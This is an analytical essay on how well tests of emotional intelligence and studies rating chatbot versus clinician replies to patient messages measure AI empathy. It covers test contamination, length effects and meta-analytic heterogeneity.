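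The GECo tests offer a rough check on how much this matters. The GECo Regulation items are under copyright, and Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of the ones they compared with ChatGPT-4's. If the models were mainly repeating memorized answers, their lead should be smaller on the GECo tests than on the three open ones. Instead, they beat the paid participants by 32 points on GECo Regulation and 21 on GECo Management, compared with 9 to 17 points on the others. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the tests differ in other ways and copyrighted text can still end up in training data.

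The models' mistakes also suggest that they hadn't memorised the answers. They got 22% of the STEU wrong on average, even though its answer key is in a public file. Some may still have remembered a few items, which would have raised their scores a little.

ChatGPT-4's 105 new scenarios show that it could do more than repeat or paraphrase the old test items. But it was given the original questions and answers when it wrote them, and only people answered the new scenarios, so they don't show how ChatGPT-4 would have scored on tests it had never seen.

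In a fairer test, psychologists would write new items, agree on the answers, and give them to people and models before publishing anything. The closest existing results are mixed. ChatGPT scored 24 out of 25 on Elyoseph and colleagues' five new scenes, while GPT-4 did worse than people on the new questions in *EmoBench*. But the *EmoBench* questions were designed to be difficult for models, so they don't show how GPT-4 would have done on ordinary new questions.

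### Knowing the theory behind the test

A model could also have an unfair advantage without having seen any of the test items. The STEU covers 14 emotions, and its 42 items are divided equally between abstract, work and private-life situations. Relief is the correct answer to three items, in which a supervisor leaves, an irritating neighbour moves away and an unwanted situation stops, so anyone who knows appraisal theory's rule for relief can answer all three.

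This matters most when the theory's answer isn't the obvious one. In one question, Penny's hockey team trains hard and wins the championship, and the options include both pride and joy. In appraisal theory, reaching a goal through one's own actions leads to pride, so "joy" gets no points. But "joy" is a sensible answer, and a person who chose it might understand Penny very well. A language model has probably read a good deal about appraisal theory, which most people have never read about.

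A high STEM score depends more on knowing conventional good advice than on knowing theory. The correct answers tend to be constructive, such as explaining the problem, keeping in touch or preparing in advance. Wrong answers include never relying on a colleague again and forgetting about a friend who moves abroad. On many items, a sensible person could guess the right answer without reading the story. Giving the models only the answer options would show how much of their 78% score they could get this way.

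On other items, it is unclear whether there is a right answer. The experts' top two answers tied on three of the 44 items. In one of these, a junior employee accuses Teo of causing a fault in his equipment. Half the experts said Teo should ignore the accusation, and half said he should explain that he wasn't at fault. None chose learning more about the equipment, though the experts gave that answer the highest average rating when they rated each one. Agreeing with the key on an item like this shows very little about emotional skill.

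Still, textbook knowledge can be part of real skill. A counsellor who learned from a book that people often feel relief when a sick relative dies, and are ashamed of it, can use that to help someone. The objection is only that the tests can't tell someone who could do this from someone who knows the theory but would never think of it in a conversation.

### What the scores predict in people

Psychologists trust a test partly because its scores are related to other things the same people can do, and people's scores on these tests are closely related to their general knowledge and vocabulary. In *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, the thesis for which she developed the STEM and STEU, MacCann (2006) estimated a correlation of 0.73 between emotional ability and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and verbal skill people build up over time. In another sample, emotional ability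 had a correlation of 0.66 with general cognitive ability. She concluded that emotional intelligence is more likely to be a new component of crystallized intelligence than entirely separate from it.

The correlations for individual tests are much lower. Austin found that vocabulary correlated 0.32 with the STEU and 0.12 with the STEM. Among Schlegel and colleagues' paid participants, these correlations ranged from about zero for the STEM to 0.39 for GECo Management and averaged 0.24.

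Part of this difference comes from random error, which lowers the correlation between any two tests. MacCann's estimates use several tests for each ability to remove it. For a single pair of tests, the standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The short STEU correlated 0.37 with vocabulary, and the two tests had reliabilities of 0.41 and about 0.80. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.65, not far from MacCann's figures. The STEM's correlation with vocabulary in this sample was zero, so the same correction would leave it at zero.

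This suggests that part of the models' success comes from their extensive verbal knowledge, at least on the tests of understanding emotions. That knowledge is unlikely to explain everything, because in people the emotional tests have something in common besides vocabulary. When Austin held vocabulary and reasoning scores constant, the correlation between the STEM and the MSCEIT's understanding branch fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. The same correlation for the STEU fell further, from 0.44 to 0.33, but the drop was not statistically significant.

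STEU scores also correlate with skill at reading faces. Austin showed students photographs that blended two expressions, such as anger and fear, and asked which emotion was stronger. The correlation between this task and the STEU was 0.30. In another task, students had to spot sad faces that appeared for a fraction of a second. Students with high STEU scores did better only when the faces appeared for longer than about a twentieth of a second. The STEM had no significant correlation with either task.

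The correlation with reading faces shows why evidence from people may not apply to models. People learn what relief is, and how to recognise it in a face, mostly by living among other people, so a written test is a useful, if imperfect, measure of both skills. A model that learned about relief by reading has not had this experience, so its STEU score does not indicate how well it reads faces. The same problem arises with tact, timing and anything else that people usually learn alongside the answers to test questions.

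Even in people, the scores predict life outcomes only weakly. In MacCann's study of 207 psychology students, STEU scores accounted for an extra 8% of the variation in psychology grades after she controlled for vocabulary and personality. STEM scores didn't predict grades, but they accounted for an extra 4% of the variation in life satisfaction. Among 149 adults from Sydney, people with higher STEM scores reported less anxiety, depression and stress. But in a third study, of 181 students, neither test was related to life satisfaction, loneliness or stress. Austin cites a review in which measures of emotional intelligence generally added 5% or less to predictions based on intelligence and personality.

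A chatbot has no grades or life satisfaction for its test scores to predict. The equivalent would be to check whether higher-scoring models are better to talk to, which would require comparing many models with widely different scores. The six models in the 2025 study averaged between 76% and 84%, too narrow a range to learn much from. When Lv and colleagues compared nine newer models, the models' rankings on questions often differed from their rankings in conversation.

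### False beliefs and altered questions

Researchers have already had a similar dispute about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In a classic test, Tom puts his sandwich in the fridge and goes out, and his sister moves it to the cupboard. The person taking the test is asked where Tom will look first. To answer "the fridge", they have to keep track of Tom's false belief as well as where the sandwich is.

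Michal Kosinski found that newer language models did better on theory of mind tasks than older ones, and suggested that theory of mind might develop as a by-product of better language skills. Tomer Ullman argued in 2023 that models failed when he made trivial changes to the tasks. For instance, a story in which Tom's sister moves his sandwich out of the fridge while he is away could be changed so that he watches her through the window. A model that relies on the familiar pattern would still answer "the fridge" when asked where Tom thinks the sandwich is. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on theory of mind, and Schlegel and colleagues cite their study as evidence that models are at least on a par with many people.

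Ullman's results are from early 2023 and are a poor guide to what models can do now, but his method works for any model and would suit the emotional tests well. For example, the question about Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor is leaving, could add that she was also the only manager who supported his application for promotion, and that the decision is next week. Relief would still fit the usual pattern, but "regret" and "sadness" would be more plausible than before. A model that follows the details should become less sure of "relief", while one that relies on the pattern should answer as before. *EmoBench* used the same principle in its example of a teacher who gives F as the highest mark.

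People would need to answer the altered questions too, because they also follow familiar patterns. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. A model that makes this kind of mistake may likewise have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. If models made many more of these mistakes than people on altered versions of the five standard tests, it would be good evidence that the original scores overstate the models' understanding. If the models did as well as before, memorised answers would be a much less plausible explanation for their original scores.

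### Best effort and usual conduct

People don't always use the emotional skills they have, and Schlegel and colleagues argue that this gives models an advantage. Moods and competing demands get in the way, and people sometimes misread others on purpose, which psychologists call motivated inaccuracy. They say a model can perform at its best in every interaction. If they are right, the tests understate the models' advantage, because people fall further below their test performance in everyday interactions than models do.

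There is little evidence that models perform at their best in every interaction, even though they don't get tired. Their scores were fairly stable when they took the same test ten times with the same instructions, but that doesn't show that a model would use the same knowledge on a different task. Some test scores also varied. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, averaged 68% on GECo Management, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The paper also cites, among its limitations, evidence that small changes in a prompt can disrupt a model's performance.

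Test questions also indicate that there is an emotional problem, describe the relevant facts and list the possible responses, so the test-taker doesn't have to work these out. Austin points out that an item on an ordinary intelligence test is a real problem to solve, whereas an item about managing emotions only requires the test-taker to say what someone should do, not to manage anyone's emotions.

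A multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well a model judges whether to respond to someone's feelings, because the question has already drawn attention to them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, and adds that she'd have done it herself if she hadn't been at the hospital with her father all night. She doesn't ask for comfort. A model that would choose the kindest of four replies to her might still send back only the formula. That might be what she wants, and a good friend would have to judge this from very little information.

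The test scores are more relevant to what a model could do for a user who instructs it carefully than to how it usually behaves, which is what someone thinking of confiding in a chatbot needs to know. Even as evidence of a model's best effort, the scores show how well it chooses between responses that psychologists have written, not how well it would write one.

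## How chatbot replies compare with those of doctors and nurses

Unlike a multiple-choice test, answering a patient's question requires a model to write a reply. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's replies with ones that physicians had already posted on a public forum. Most later studies found a smaller advantage for chatbots, and two, both in dermatology, favoured the doctors.

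### Volunteers on a public forum

The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can ask for medical advice and volunteers answer. It had about 474,000 members, and its moderators check the credentials of people who say they are health professionals. Ayers and colleagues drew 195 questions at random from October 2022, each with the first reply from a verified physician. In late December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted the full text of each question into a new ChatGPT session, which used GPT-3.5, and saved the answer.

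Three health professionals then read each question with both replies, unlabelled and in random order. The researchers had removed phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Each evaluator chose the better reply, then rated both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "empathy or bedside manner". The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations (three for each of 195 questions).

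| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average empathy rating | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Replies rated empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Replies with an average empathy rating below 3 | 80.5% | 14.9% |
| Average quality rating | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Replies rated good or very good in quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |

Nine of the physicians' replies (4.6%) and 88 of ChatGPT's (45.1%) averaged at least 4 across their three ratings, so more than half of ChatGPT's replies also fell below that cut-off. The paper also gives the difference as a ratio of 9.8 to 1. This sounds more dramatic than the 1.5-point gap between the average ratings because so few of the physicians' replies came near the cut-off.

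One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, described when to get medical help, and added that blindness was unlikely. Its reply scored 4.67 for empathy, compared with 2.33 for the physician's.

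Another person had run into a metal bar and hurt their head. The physician listed the warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The three evaluators gave the physician's reply a higher quality score than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all of them preferred ChatGPT's.

These physicians were answering strangers, in public and for free. They had no medical records and would probably never hear from the person again. Nobody had asked them to be comforting, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. A brief answer to a stranger can be useful, but it is a poor guide to how the same doctor would write to a long-term patient. Ayers and colleagues call the forum setting their main limitation. They used it partly because ChatGPT did not then comply with American privacy law on medical records.

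The five evaluators were also coauthors of the paper. They weren't told which replies came from ChatGPT, but anyone who had used it could probably have guessed. They did not check the medical facts separately. Their ratings of empathy and quality had a correlation of 0.59 for the physicians' replies, so some of the low empathy scores may reflect a low opinion of the advice.

*Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024) compared replies to 200 questions about cancer from the same forum. The researchers told three chatbots to keep to about 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. Six specialists in cancer and palliative care rated the replies, with three rating each one. The average empathy scores out of 5 were 2.43 for the physicians, 3.17 for GPT-3.5, 3.28 for GPT-4 and 3.62 for Anthropic's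 Claude. Claude's replies exceeded the limit, averaging 198 words, but the two GPT models kept fairly close to it and still scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the physicians.

The specialists also rated perceived cognitive and emotional empathy separately. GPT-4 scored 3.22 on both, while the physicians scored 2.46 on cognitive empathy and 2.36 on emotional empathy.

### Fifteen studies pooled

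Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched for every study up to November 2024 that compared a language model with health professionals on empathy, using questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of the 15 studies they found, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the professionals. The other two, both in dermatology, favoured the doctors.

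The studies used different scales, so Howcroft and colleagues converted each result into a standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between the average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. They could pool 13 studies, including one of the dermatology studies, but not Chen and colleagues' study, which had tested several models on the same questions. The average SMD was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20.

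To see what 0.87 means, suppose that the ratings of chatbot and human replies both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Pick one reply of each kind at random. The chatbot's rating minus the human's will average 0.87*s*, and the standard deviation of this difference is √(*s*² + *s*²) = *s*√2. The chance that the difference is above zero is

P = Φ(0.87/√2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean. So the chatbot's reply would get the higher rating about 73% of the time. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 65% and 80%. The table applies the same formula to each of the 13 studies.

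| Who wrote the human replies | Model | SMD | Chance that the chatbot's reply is rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers, to complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| Volunteer physicians on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Physicians, to general questions on a German website | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Physicians on Reddit, to questions about blood tests | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
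| Surgeons, to questions about the thyroid | GPT-4 | 1.42 | 84% |
| Mental health professionals, to questions on Reddit | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Plastic surgery staff, to questions about breast reconstruction | GPT-4 | 0.83 | 72% |
| Physicians, to questions about autism | GPT-4 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Reception nurses, to outpatients | GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | 71% |
| Doctors, nurses and other staff, to their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
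| Rheumatologists, to questions about lupus | GPT-4 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Neurologists, to questions about multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dermatologists, to their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

The results vary far more than chance would explain. The usual measure of this is I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences and not sampling error:

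I² = 1 − (k − 1)/Q

Here *k* is the number of studies, and *Q* measures how widely their results scatter around the average, relative to each study's precision. If all 13 studies had measured the same effect, *Q* would be about 12. The review's I² of 97% implies that *Q* was about 400.

So 0.87 is an average of very different situations and a poor prediction for any one of them. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that the true effects in the nine GPT-4 studies have a variance of 0.19. The average for those studies is 1.03, with a standard error of about 0.16. The likely range for a new study of the same general kind is therefore

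1.03 ± 2.36 × √(0.19 + 0.16²) ≈ −0.1 to 2.1

where 2.36 is the usual multiplier for a 95% range with this few studies. A hospital that tried GPT-4 on its own messages could find no advantage at all, or an enormous one.

The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged only 0.51, and the confidence interval (−0.14 to 1.16) includes zero. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was the warmer model, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant and most of it comes from the dermatologists' result of −0.99. The other three GPT-3.5 results have a simple average of 0.95. When Chen and colleagues gave both models the same questions, GPT-4 scored only 0.11 points higher.

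### Who did the rating

None of the 15 studies asked the patients who wrote the messages what they thought of the replies. The raters were mostly clinicians, students, members of the public, or patients with the same illness. Howcroft and colleagues point out that patients and professionals often disagree about how empathetic a clinician is, so the patients' own ratings might have differed.

The lupus study shows how much the choice of rater can matter. Rheumatologists who read the Chinese versions of the replies rated GPT-4's significantly higher than those written by their colleagues, by 0.48 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while patients saw no clear difference. With the English versions, patients rated GPT-4's replies 1.32 points higher, and the rheumatologists saw no clear difference.

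The measures were also crude. Eleven of the 15 studies asked for a single rating of empathy, and only one, the multiple sclerosis study, used a validated questionnaire. This was the Consultation and Relational Empathy scale, which has ten questions on matters such as listening and understanding. The raters were patients with the disease, and *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, 2026) puts their number at 1,133. GPT-3.5 scored 1.38 points higher than the neurologists on the scale, which runs from 10 to 50.

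The study with the best questionnaire, and with more than a thousand patients as raters, found almost no difference. This result is not conclusive, because the study covered only four questions and the two reviews disagree about whether all the patients were unaware of who had written each reply. But it suggests that the gap might be smaller when people who have the illness rate replies with a more careful measure than when doctors quickly rate them from 1 to 5.

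All the ratings were based on text. Even in the study of reception nurses, where outpatients spoke to the system and heard its answers, the raters only read a transcript, so a nurse would get no credit for leaning forward and waiting for a frightened patient to finish. Howcroft and colleagues note that written messages are a fairly small but growing part of medical care.

Only two of the 15 studies used replies that clinicians had written to their own patients with access to the medical records. Most real messages depend on those records. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a language model classified 163 questions that patients had sent to physicians. It labeled 91% as impossible to answer without the patient's own information, such as test results or past treatment, which a stranger on Reddit wouldn't have.

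In two of the studies, the clinicians knew the person they were writing to. Healio's *Empathic AI responses to patient inquires could be the answer* (2024) describes one, from New York University, in which primary care doctors reviewed 175 drafts by GPT-4 and 169 replies by staff. The doctors decided whether they could use each reply and could then tick empathy as one of the reasons, rather than rating empathy directly. GPT-4 came out ahead, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.48. In the other study, dermatologists did better than the chatbot. Both are among the chatbots' four weakest results out of 13, while the four studies with the largest gaps include volunteers on Reddit and officers answering complaints. The chatbots' lead may well shrink when clinicians know the patient, but two studies are too few to settle this.

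### The dermatology exceptions

The −0.99 comes from a study in which dermatologists and GPT-3.5 answered messages from the dermatologists' patients. Physicians who read both sets of replies rated the dermatologists as significantly more empathetic. Non-physicians also rated the dermatologists higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The other exception tested Med-PaLM 2, a model built to answer medical questions, in live chats with patients. A human expert reviewed its messages and blocked unsafe ones. Patients could upload pictures of their skin, but the model received only a person's description of each one. Researchers counted phrases in the transcripts that expressed appreciation, acknowledgement or compassion, rather than collecting empathy ratings. The dermatologists used more of these phrases overall, though the model used more that expressed compassion.

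Dermatology itself may have little to do with the results of these two studies. Neither used GPT-4, which did better than the human writers in all nine studies that tested it. One study compared the model with doctors who knew their patients. The other counted empathetic phrases, a method that penalises writers who show understanding without using a stock phrase. Med-PaLM 2 had no instruction to sound empathetic, but neither did the chatbots that did better than humans in other studies.

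Jacobs, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2026) also doubt that skin problems are especially hard for chatbots. In *Large language models versus healthcare professionals in providing medical information*, they cite a study in which a model did better than people on some dermatology questions. One way to test this would be to give GPT-4 or a newer model the messages that GPT-3.5 answered, along with the patients' records.

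### Later reviews

Richter's meta-analysis appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2026 and covers studies up to March 2025. It reports an SMD of 1.02 for empathy (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60, I² = 73%), pooled from only four studies. Six of Richter's ten studies are also among Howcroft and colleagues' 15, so the result is not independent support for the earlier estimate.

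It is also unclear which four studies produced the SMD of 1.02. One passage lists the studies of the German website, multiple sclerosis, autism and inflammatory bowel disease, while another seems to replace the bowel disease study with Ayers and colleagues. The first list is hard to reconcile with 1.02 because its SMDs average about 0.6. Howcroft and colleagues give 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for the first three studies, and Richter puts the fourth at about zero.

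The individual studies in Richter's review are more informative than the pooled number. In the study of inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT averaged 3.98 out of 5 for empathy and gastroenterologists 3.95. Both scores are fairly high, so the gap was small because the specialists did well. In the autism study, raters found ChatGPT's replies more empathetic but physicians' replies more useful, and preferred the physicians' replies overall (47% of the time, against 35% for ChatGPT and 18% for another chatbot). This qualifies the 78.6% reported by Ayers and colleagues, because it shows that raters can find one reply more empathetic and still prefer another.

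Patients gave high ratings to GPT-4's answers to the German website's questions, even when physicians had marked those answers as potentially harmful. High ratings from patients therefore don't show that an answer is safe. The physicians still marked fewer of GPT-4's answers as potentially harmful than of the human experts' answers.

Jacobs and colleagues reviewed 20 studies up to June 2025, most of them about accuracy. Twelve favoured the models, six were mixed and two favoured professionals. On empathy alone, some results favoured the models and others favoured professionals. Few of the studies used real patient messages. Most took common questions from medical websites or had doctors write the questions.

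In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a newer study from intensive care, 30 health professionals rated texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 43% of the texts physicians wrote alone scored 4 or more for empathy, compared with 42% of those the AI wrote alone and 85% of the AI drafts that physicians revised.

The AI's 42% is close to ChatGPT's 45% in Ayers and colleagues' study, but the physicians' 43% is more than nine times the volunteer doctors' 4.6%. The scales and raters differed, so the similarity between the two AI figures may be a coincidence. Still, doctors explaining the end of a life to a family presumably choose their words more carefully than doctors answering strangers on Reddit, and a chatbot's lead depends heavily on which group it is compared with.

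### Warm drafts that ask no questions

Hospitals are mainly interested in chatbots as a way to draft replies, which a doctor or nurse then corrects and sends. At Dartmouth, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues studied this in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), using 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and the primary care staff of a rural American health system. With help from doctors and nurses, they identified eight things a good reply might contain, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, or a plan in case things get worse. A trained classifier then checked each reply for them.

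The table gives the share of replies that contained five of the eight elements. It covers three small open models, first with no special guidance, then with a prompt that explained the elements, and finally after extra training on examples built around them.

| The reply contains | Clinicians | Models, no guidance | Models, with prompt | Models, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
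| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 28% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% | 79% | 31% |

The models' lead on empathy is small here, but the clinicians' 85% is probably higher than it would be in everyday practice. That figure averages replies that staff had actually sent with "ideal" replies that paid clinicians wrote for the study, using a form with a separate box for each element. The form will also have raised the number of questions in the clinicians' replies.

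Without guidance, the models almost never asked a question and went straight to explaining and treating the problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes Sarah Preum, who co-led the study, as saying that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". It gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication who wrote in about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that her medication might require a change in diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

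That goes a little beyond the data. Simply telling the models about the eight elements raised the share that asked about symptoms from 2% to 26%, so part of the problem was that they hadn't been asked to. The figures in the table also come only from models with about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The team tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open OpenAI model on 100 partly synthetic messages, but doesn't give the same breakdown for them.

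In the headline of *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*, Connecticut Public also wrote that AI "overdiagnoses and overtreats". In the study, Seegmiller and colleagues measured how often the AI's drafts offered an assessment or a treatment. They warn that this could lead to overdiagnosis, but they did not count wrong diagnoses, and no draft went to a patient.

They also estimated that clinicians would have to make about 25% fewer changes with drafts from the best models than if they started from nothing. A draft written by another clinician would save 24%. Doctors and nurses evidently write very different replies to the same patient, so a draft that doesn't match one clinician's reply isn't necessarily bad.

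AI-drafted replies to patients contain errors, and doctors may not reliably catch them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a study in which most of the primary care physicians missed serious mistakes in AI drafts. Warmth is easier to achieve than accuracy, and Preum calls empathy "low hanging fruit" for language models in her interview with Connecticut Public. Her team next plans to study how doctors and patients rate the model it trained.

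### Why doctors' replies score low

Jeremy Howick, one of Howcroft's co-authors, thinks the results say more about medicine than about chatbots. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, argues that health systems have trained the warmth out of doctors' work. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records, and have to follow set protocols. At least a third of general practitioners worldwide report burnout, which wears down their capacity for empathy. On his account, this forces doctors to "play the bot game", so it is no surprise when the bot wins. (He also writes that the raters used validated tools, which his own review contradicts for 14 of the 15 studies.)

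For *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, researchers coded replies from an online forum and found that the physicians' replies came across as much more hurried than ChatGPT's. According to Preum, the doctors and nurses whom the Dartmouth team interviewed all said they wanted to write with empathy.

But none of the studies compared burnt-out doctors with rested ones, and the results don't fit Howick's explanation very well. If paperwork and protocols were the main cause, chatbots should have their biggest lead over clinicians who are answering their own patients through a hospital's system. The lead was modest or reversed in the two studies that made this comparison, and much bigger over the volunteers on Reddit, who had no forms to fill in and could stop whenever they liked, though they may have been tired from their day jobs.

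Lack of time may not fully explain why clinicians' replies in the Dartmouth data were short. Four experienced nurses replied to 300 real patient messages after being asked what they would include if they had unlimited time, and their replies averaged 53 words. The replies that 196 clinicians had sent to another 300 patients during ordinary work averaged 55 words. Clinicians may simply think replies to patients should be short, because a patient with a simple question wants the answer.

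A short reply can still be kind. A fairer test of Howick's view would have the same doctors answer similar messages on a busy day and a quiet day, then ask the patients how the replies felt. If the quiet-day replies closed most of the gap with chatbot replies, hospitals could get warmer messages by giving doctors more time instead of using a chatbot.

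## What raters take for empathy in a written reply

Chatbot replies differ from doctors' replies in many ways, so a higher empathy rating doesn't show what the raters liked. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* lists some of the differences between ChatGPT's and doctors' replies on an online forum. ChatGPT's replies contained more validation (telling people that their feelings make sense), more praise for seeking help, and more medical and emotional information. They were also more clearly structured and gave fewer orders. Any of these differences could have raised the ratings. To find out which ones did, researchers need to change one feature and hold the others constant, or at least compare replies that are alike in some respect, but few studies have done either.

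### Length

The most obvious difference is length. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long as the physicians', and the researchers concede that evaluators might have mistaken length for empathy. To check, they looked separately at the physicians' longer replies.

| Physician replies included | Evaluations that preferred ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| All | 78.6% |
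| Longer than the median | 71.4% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% |

The doctors' longer replies also scored higher for empathy, though still significantly lower than ChatGPT's. But even the longest quarter weren't comparable in length, since that group starts at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. A doctor who writes more has probably also thought more about the person, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of effort.

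Length alone doesn't earn a high rating. One person on the forum had noticed some blood and a painful swelling. ChatGPT listed three possible causes, explained each, and described how to ease the pain, but expressed no sympathy. The reply scored 2.00 out of 5 for empathy, not far above the 1.33 for the physician's two short sentences. Another person had been coughing for weeks. ChatGPT replied with a long list of tips, but two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's few sentences.

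Extra words may matter most when a reply is very short. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. For clinicians' replies, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in raters' satisfaction. The AI's replies, which were nearly all long, showed no clear relationship between length and satisfaction. These were ratings of satisfaction, but *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that length also predicted ratings of compassion.

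In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4, which is too short, and the language model's averaged 3.4, which is slightly too long. For empathy, the physicians averaged 3.2 and the model 4.1. The physicians' ratings were higher on harder questions, rising from 2.3 to 2.6 for length and from 3.0 to 3.3 for empathy. Patients may have taken longer answers as a sign of care, but physicians may also take more care over harder questions.

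A better approach is to limit the length of the chatbot's replies, as Chen and colleagues did for questions about cancer. Their GPT-3.5 replies averaged 136 words, compared with 125 for the physicians' replies. Ayers and colleagues had tested GPT-3.5 on questions from the same forum without a limit, so comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how much length affects empathy ratings.

| | Physicians' empathy score | GPT-3.5's empathy score | Gap |
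|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues, no limit | 2.15 | 3.65 | 1.50 |
| Chen and colleagues, about 125 words | 2.43 | 3.17 | 0.74 |

The gap is half as large in the second study, mostly because GPT-3.5 scored lower. The studies used different questions, raters and scale labels, so half is only a rough estimate of how much of the lead on this forum was due to length.

Chen and colleagues also matched only the average length. Their confidence intervals imply a standard deviation in length of more than 80 words for the physicians' replies and about 10 for GPT-4's. Many of the physicians' replies must have been far shorter than the chatbot replies that the specialists read beside them. Matching length within each pair of replies would be a stricter test and might shrink the gap further.

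For *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT for ordinary and brief replies to ten patient messages. Medical students rated the replies for empathy. The chatbots' replies averaged 2.9 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.0 for replies from surgeons and other staff.

It is unclear whether the brief replies kept this advantage. Soroudi's conference abstract reports that they did, with an average of 2.875 against 2.013. But it gives the same averages and standard deviations for the comparison with all the chatbot replies. This looks like a copying error, since the two sets have different readability scores. The abstract of the journal article gives the brief replies' accuracy and readability but not their empathy score. Even a correct figure would be weak evidence, because the study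 had only ten questions and two students rating empathy.

### Practical help

A longer reply has more room for advice, and advice may be part of what people value. University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies of everyday upsets, with 1,233 participants in total. People and three language models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote supportive messages for situations such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. When the situation involved anger or fear, readers found the models' messages more supportive than people's. The models' messages also did more to make readers feel calm or happy. When the situation involved sadness, the models' and people's messages worked equally well.

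The researchers, from Manchester and Durham, then looked for the cause. They added validation to some messages and removed it from others, but this made no difference to how much the messages helped. Specific suggestions that the reader could use did help, such as a breathing technique, a step-by-step way of seeing the event differently, or a practical next step. This was true whether a person or a model had written the message.

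*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, puts the number of participants at 196 in the validation study and 188 in the study of practical suggestions. These are modest numbers for showing that something has no effect. If the validation study compared two equal groups of 98, the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting was

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/98) ≈ 0.40

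where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for an 80% chance at the 5% significance level. A smaller benefit from validation could easily have gone unnoticed.

Appraisal theory may explain why sadness was different. Anger and fear often concern something a person can still deal with, such as a housemate or an upcoming exam, while a loss that nobody can undo leaves less to give advice about. The press release doesn't report a test of this explanation.

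Practical advice can't explain the whole gap in empathy ratings between chatbots and doctors, because doctors' replies contain plenty of it. The physician's advice about bleach in the eye was clear and usable, but the reply still scored low for empathy. Doctors may offer only instructions, so the Manchester and Durham results are less relevant to them than to friends, who may offer only sympathy.

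Advice can also count against a writer. Some researchers who study supportive communication treat unsolicited advice as a failure to listen and mark it as a fault in their rating scales. GPT-5's lists of solutions may have hurt its ranking in Lv and colleagues' Chinese conversations. So a suggestion may help someone feel better and still lower the reply's empathy score, depending on what the researchers ask.

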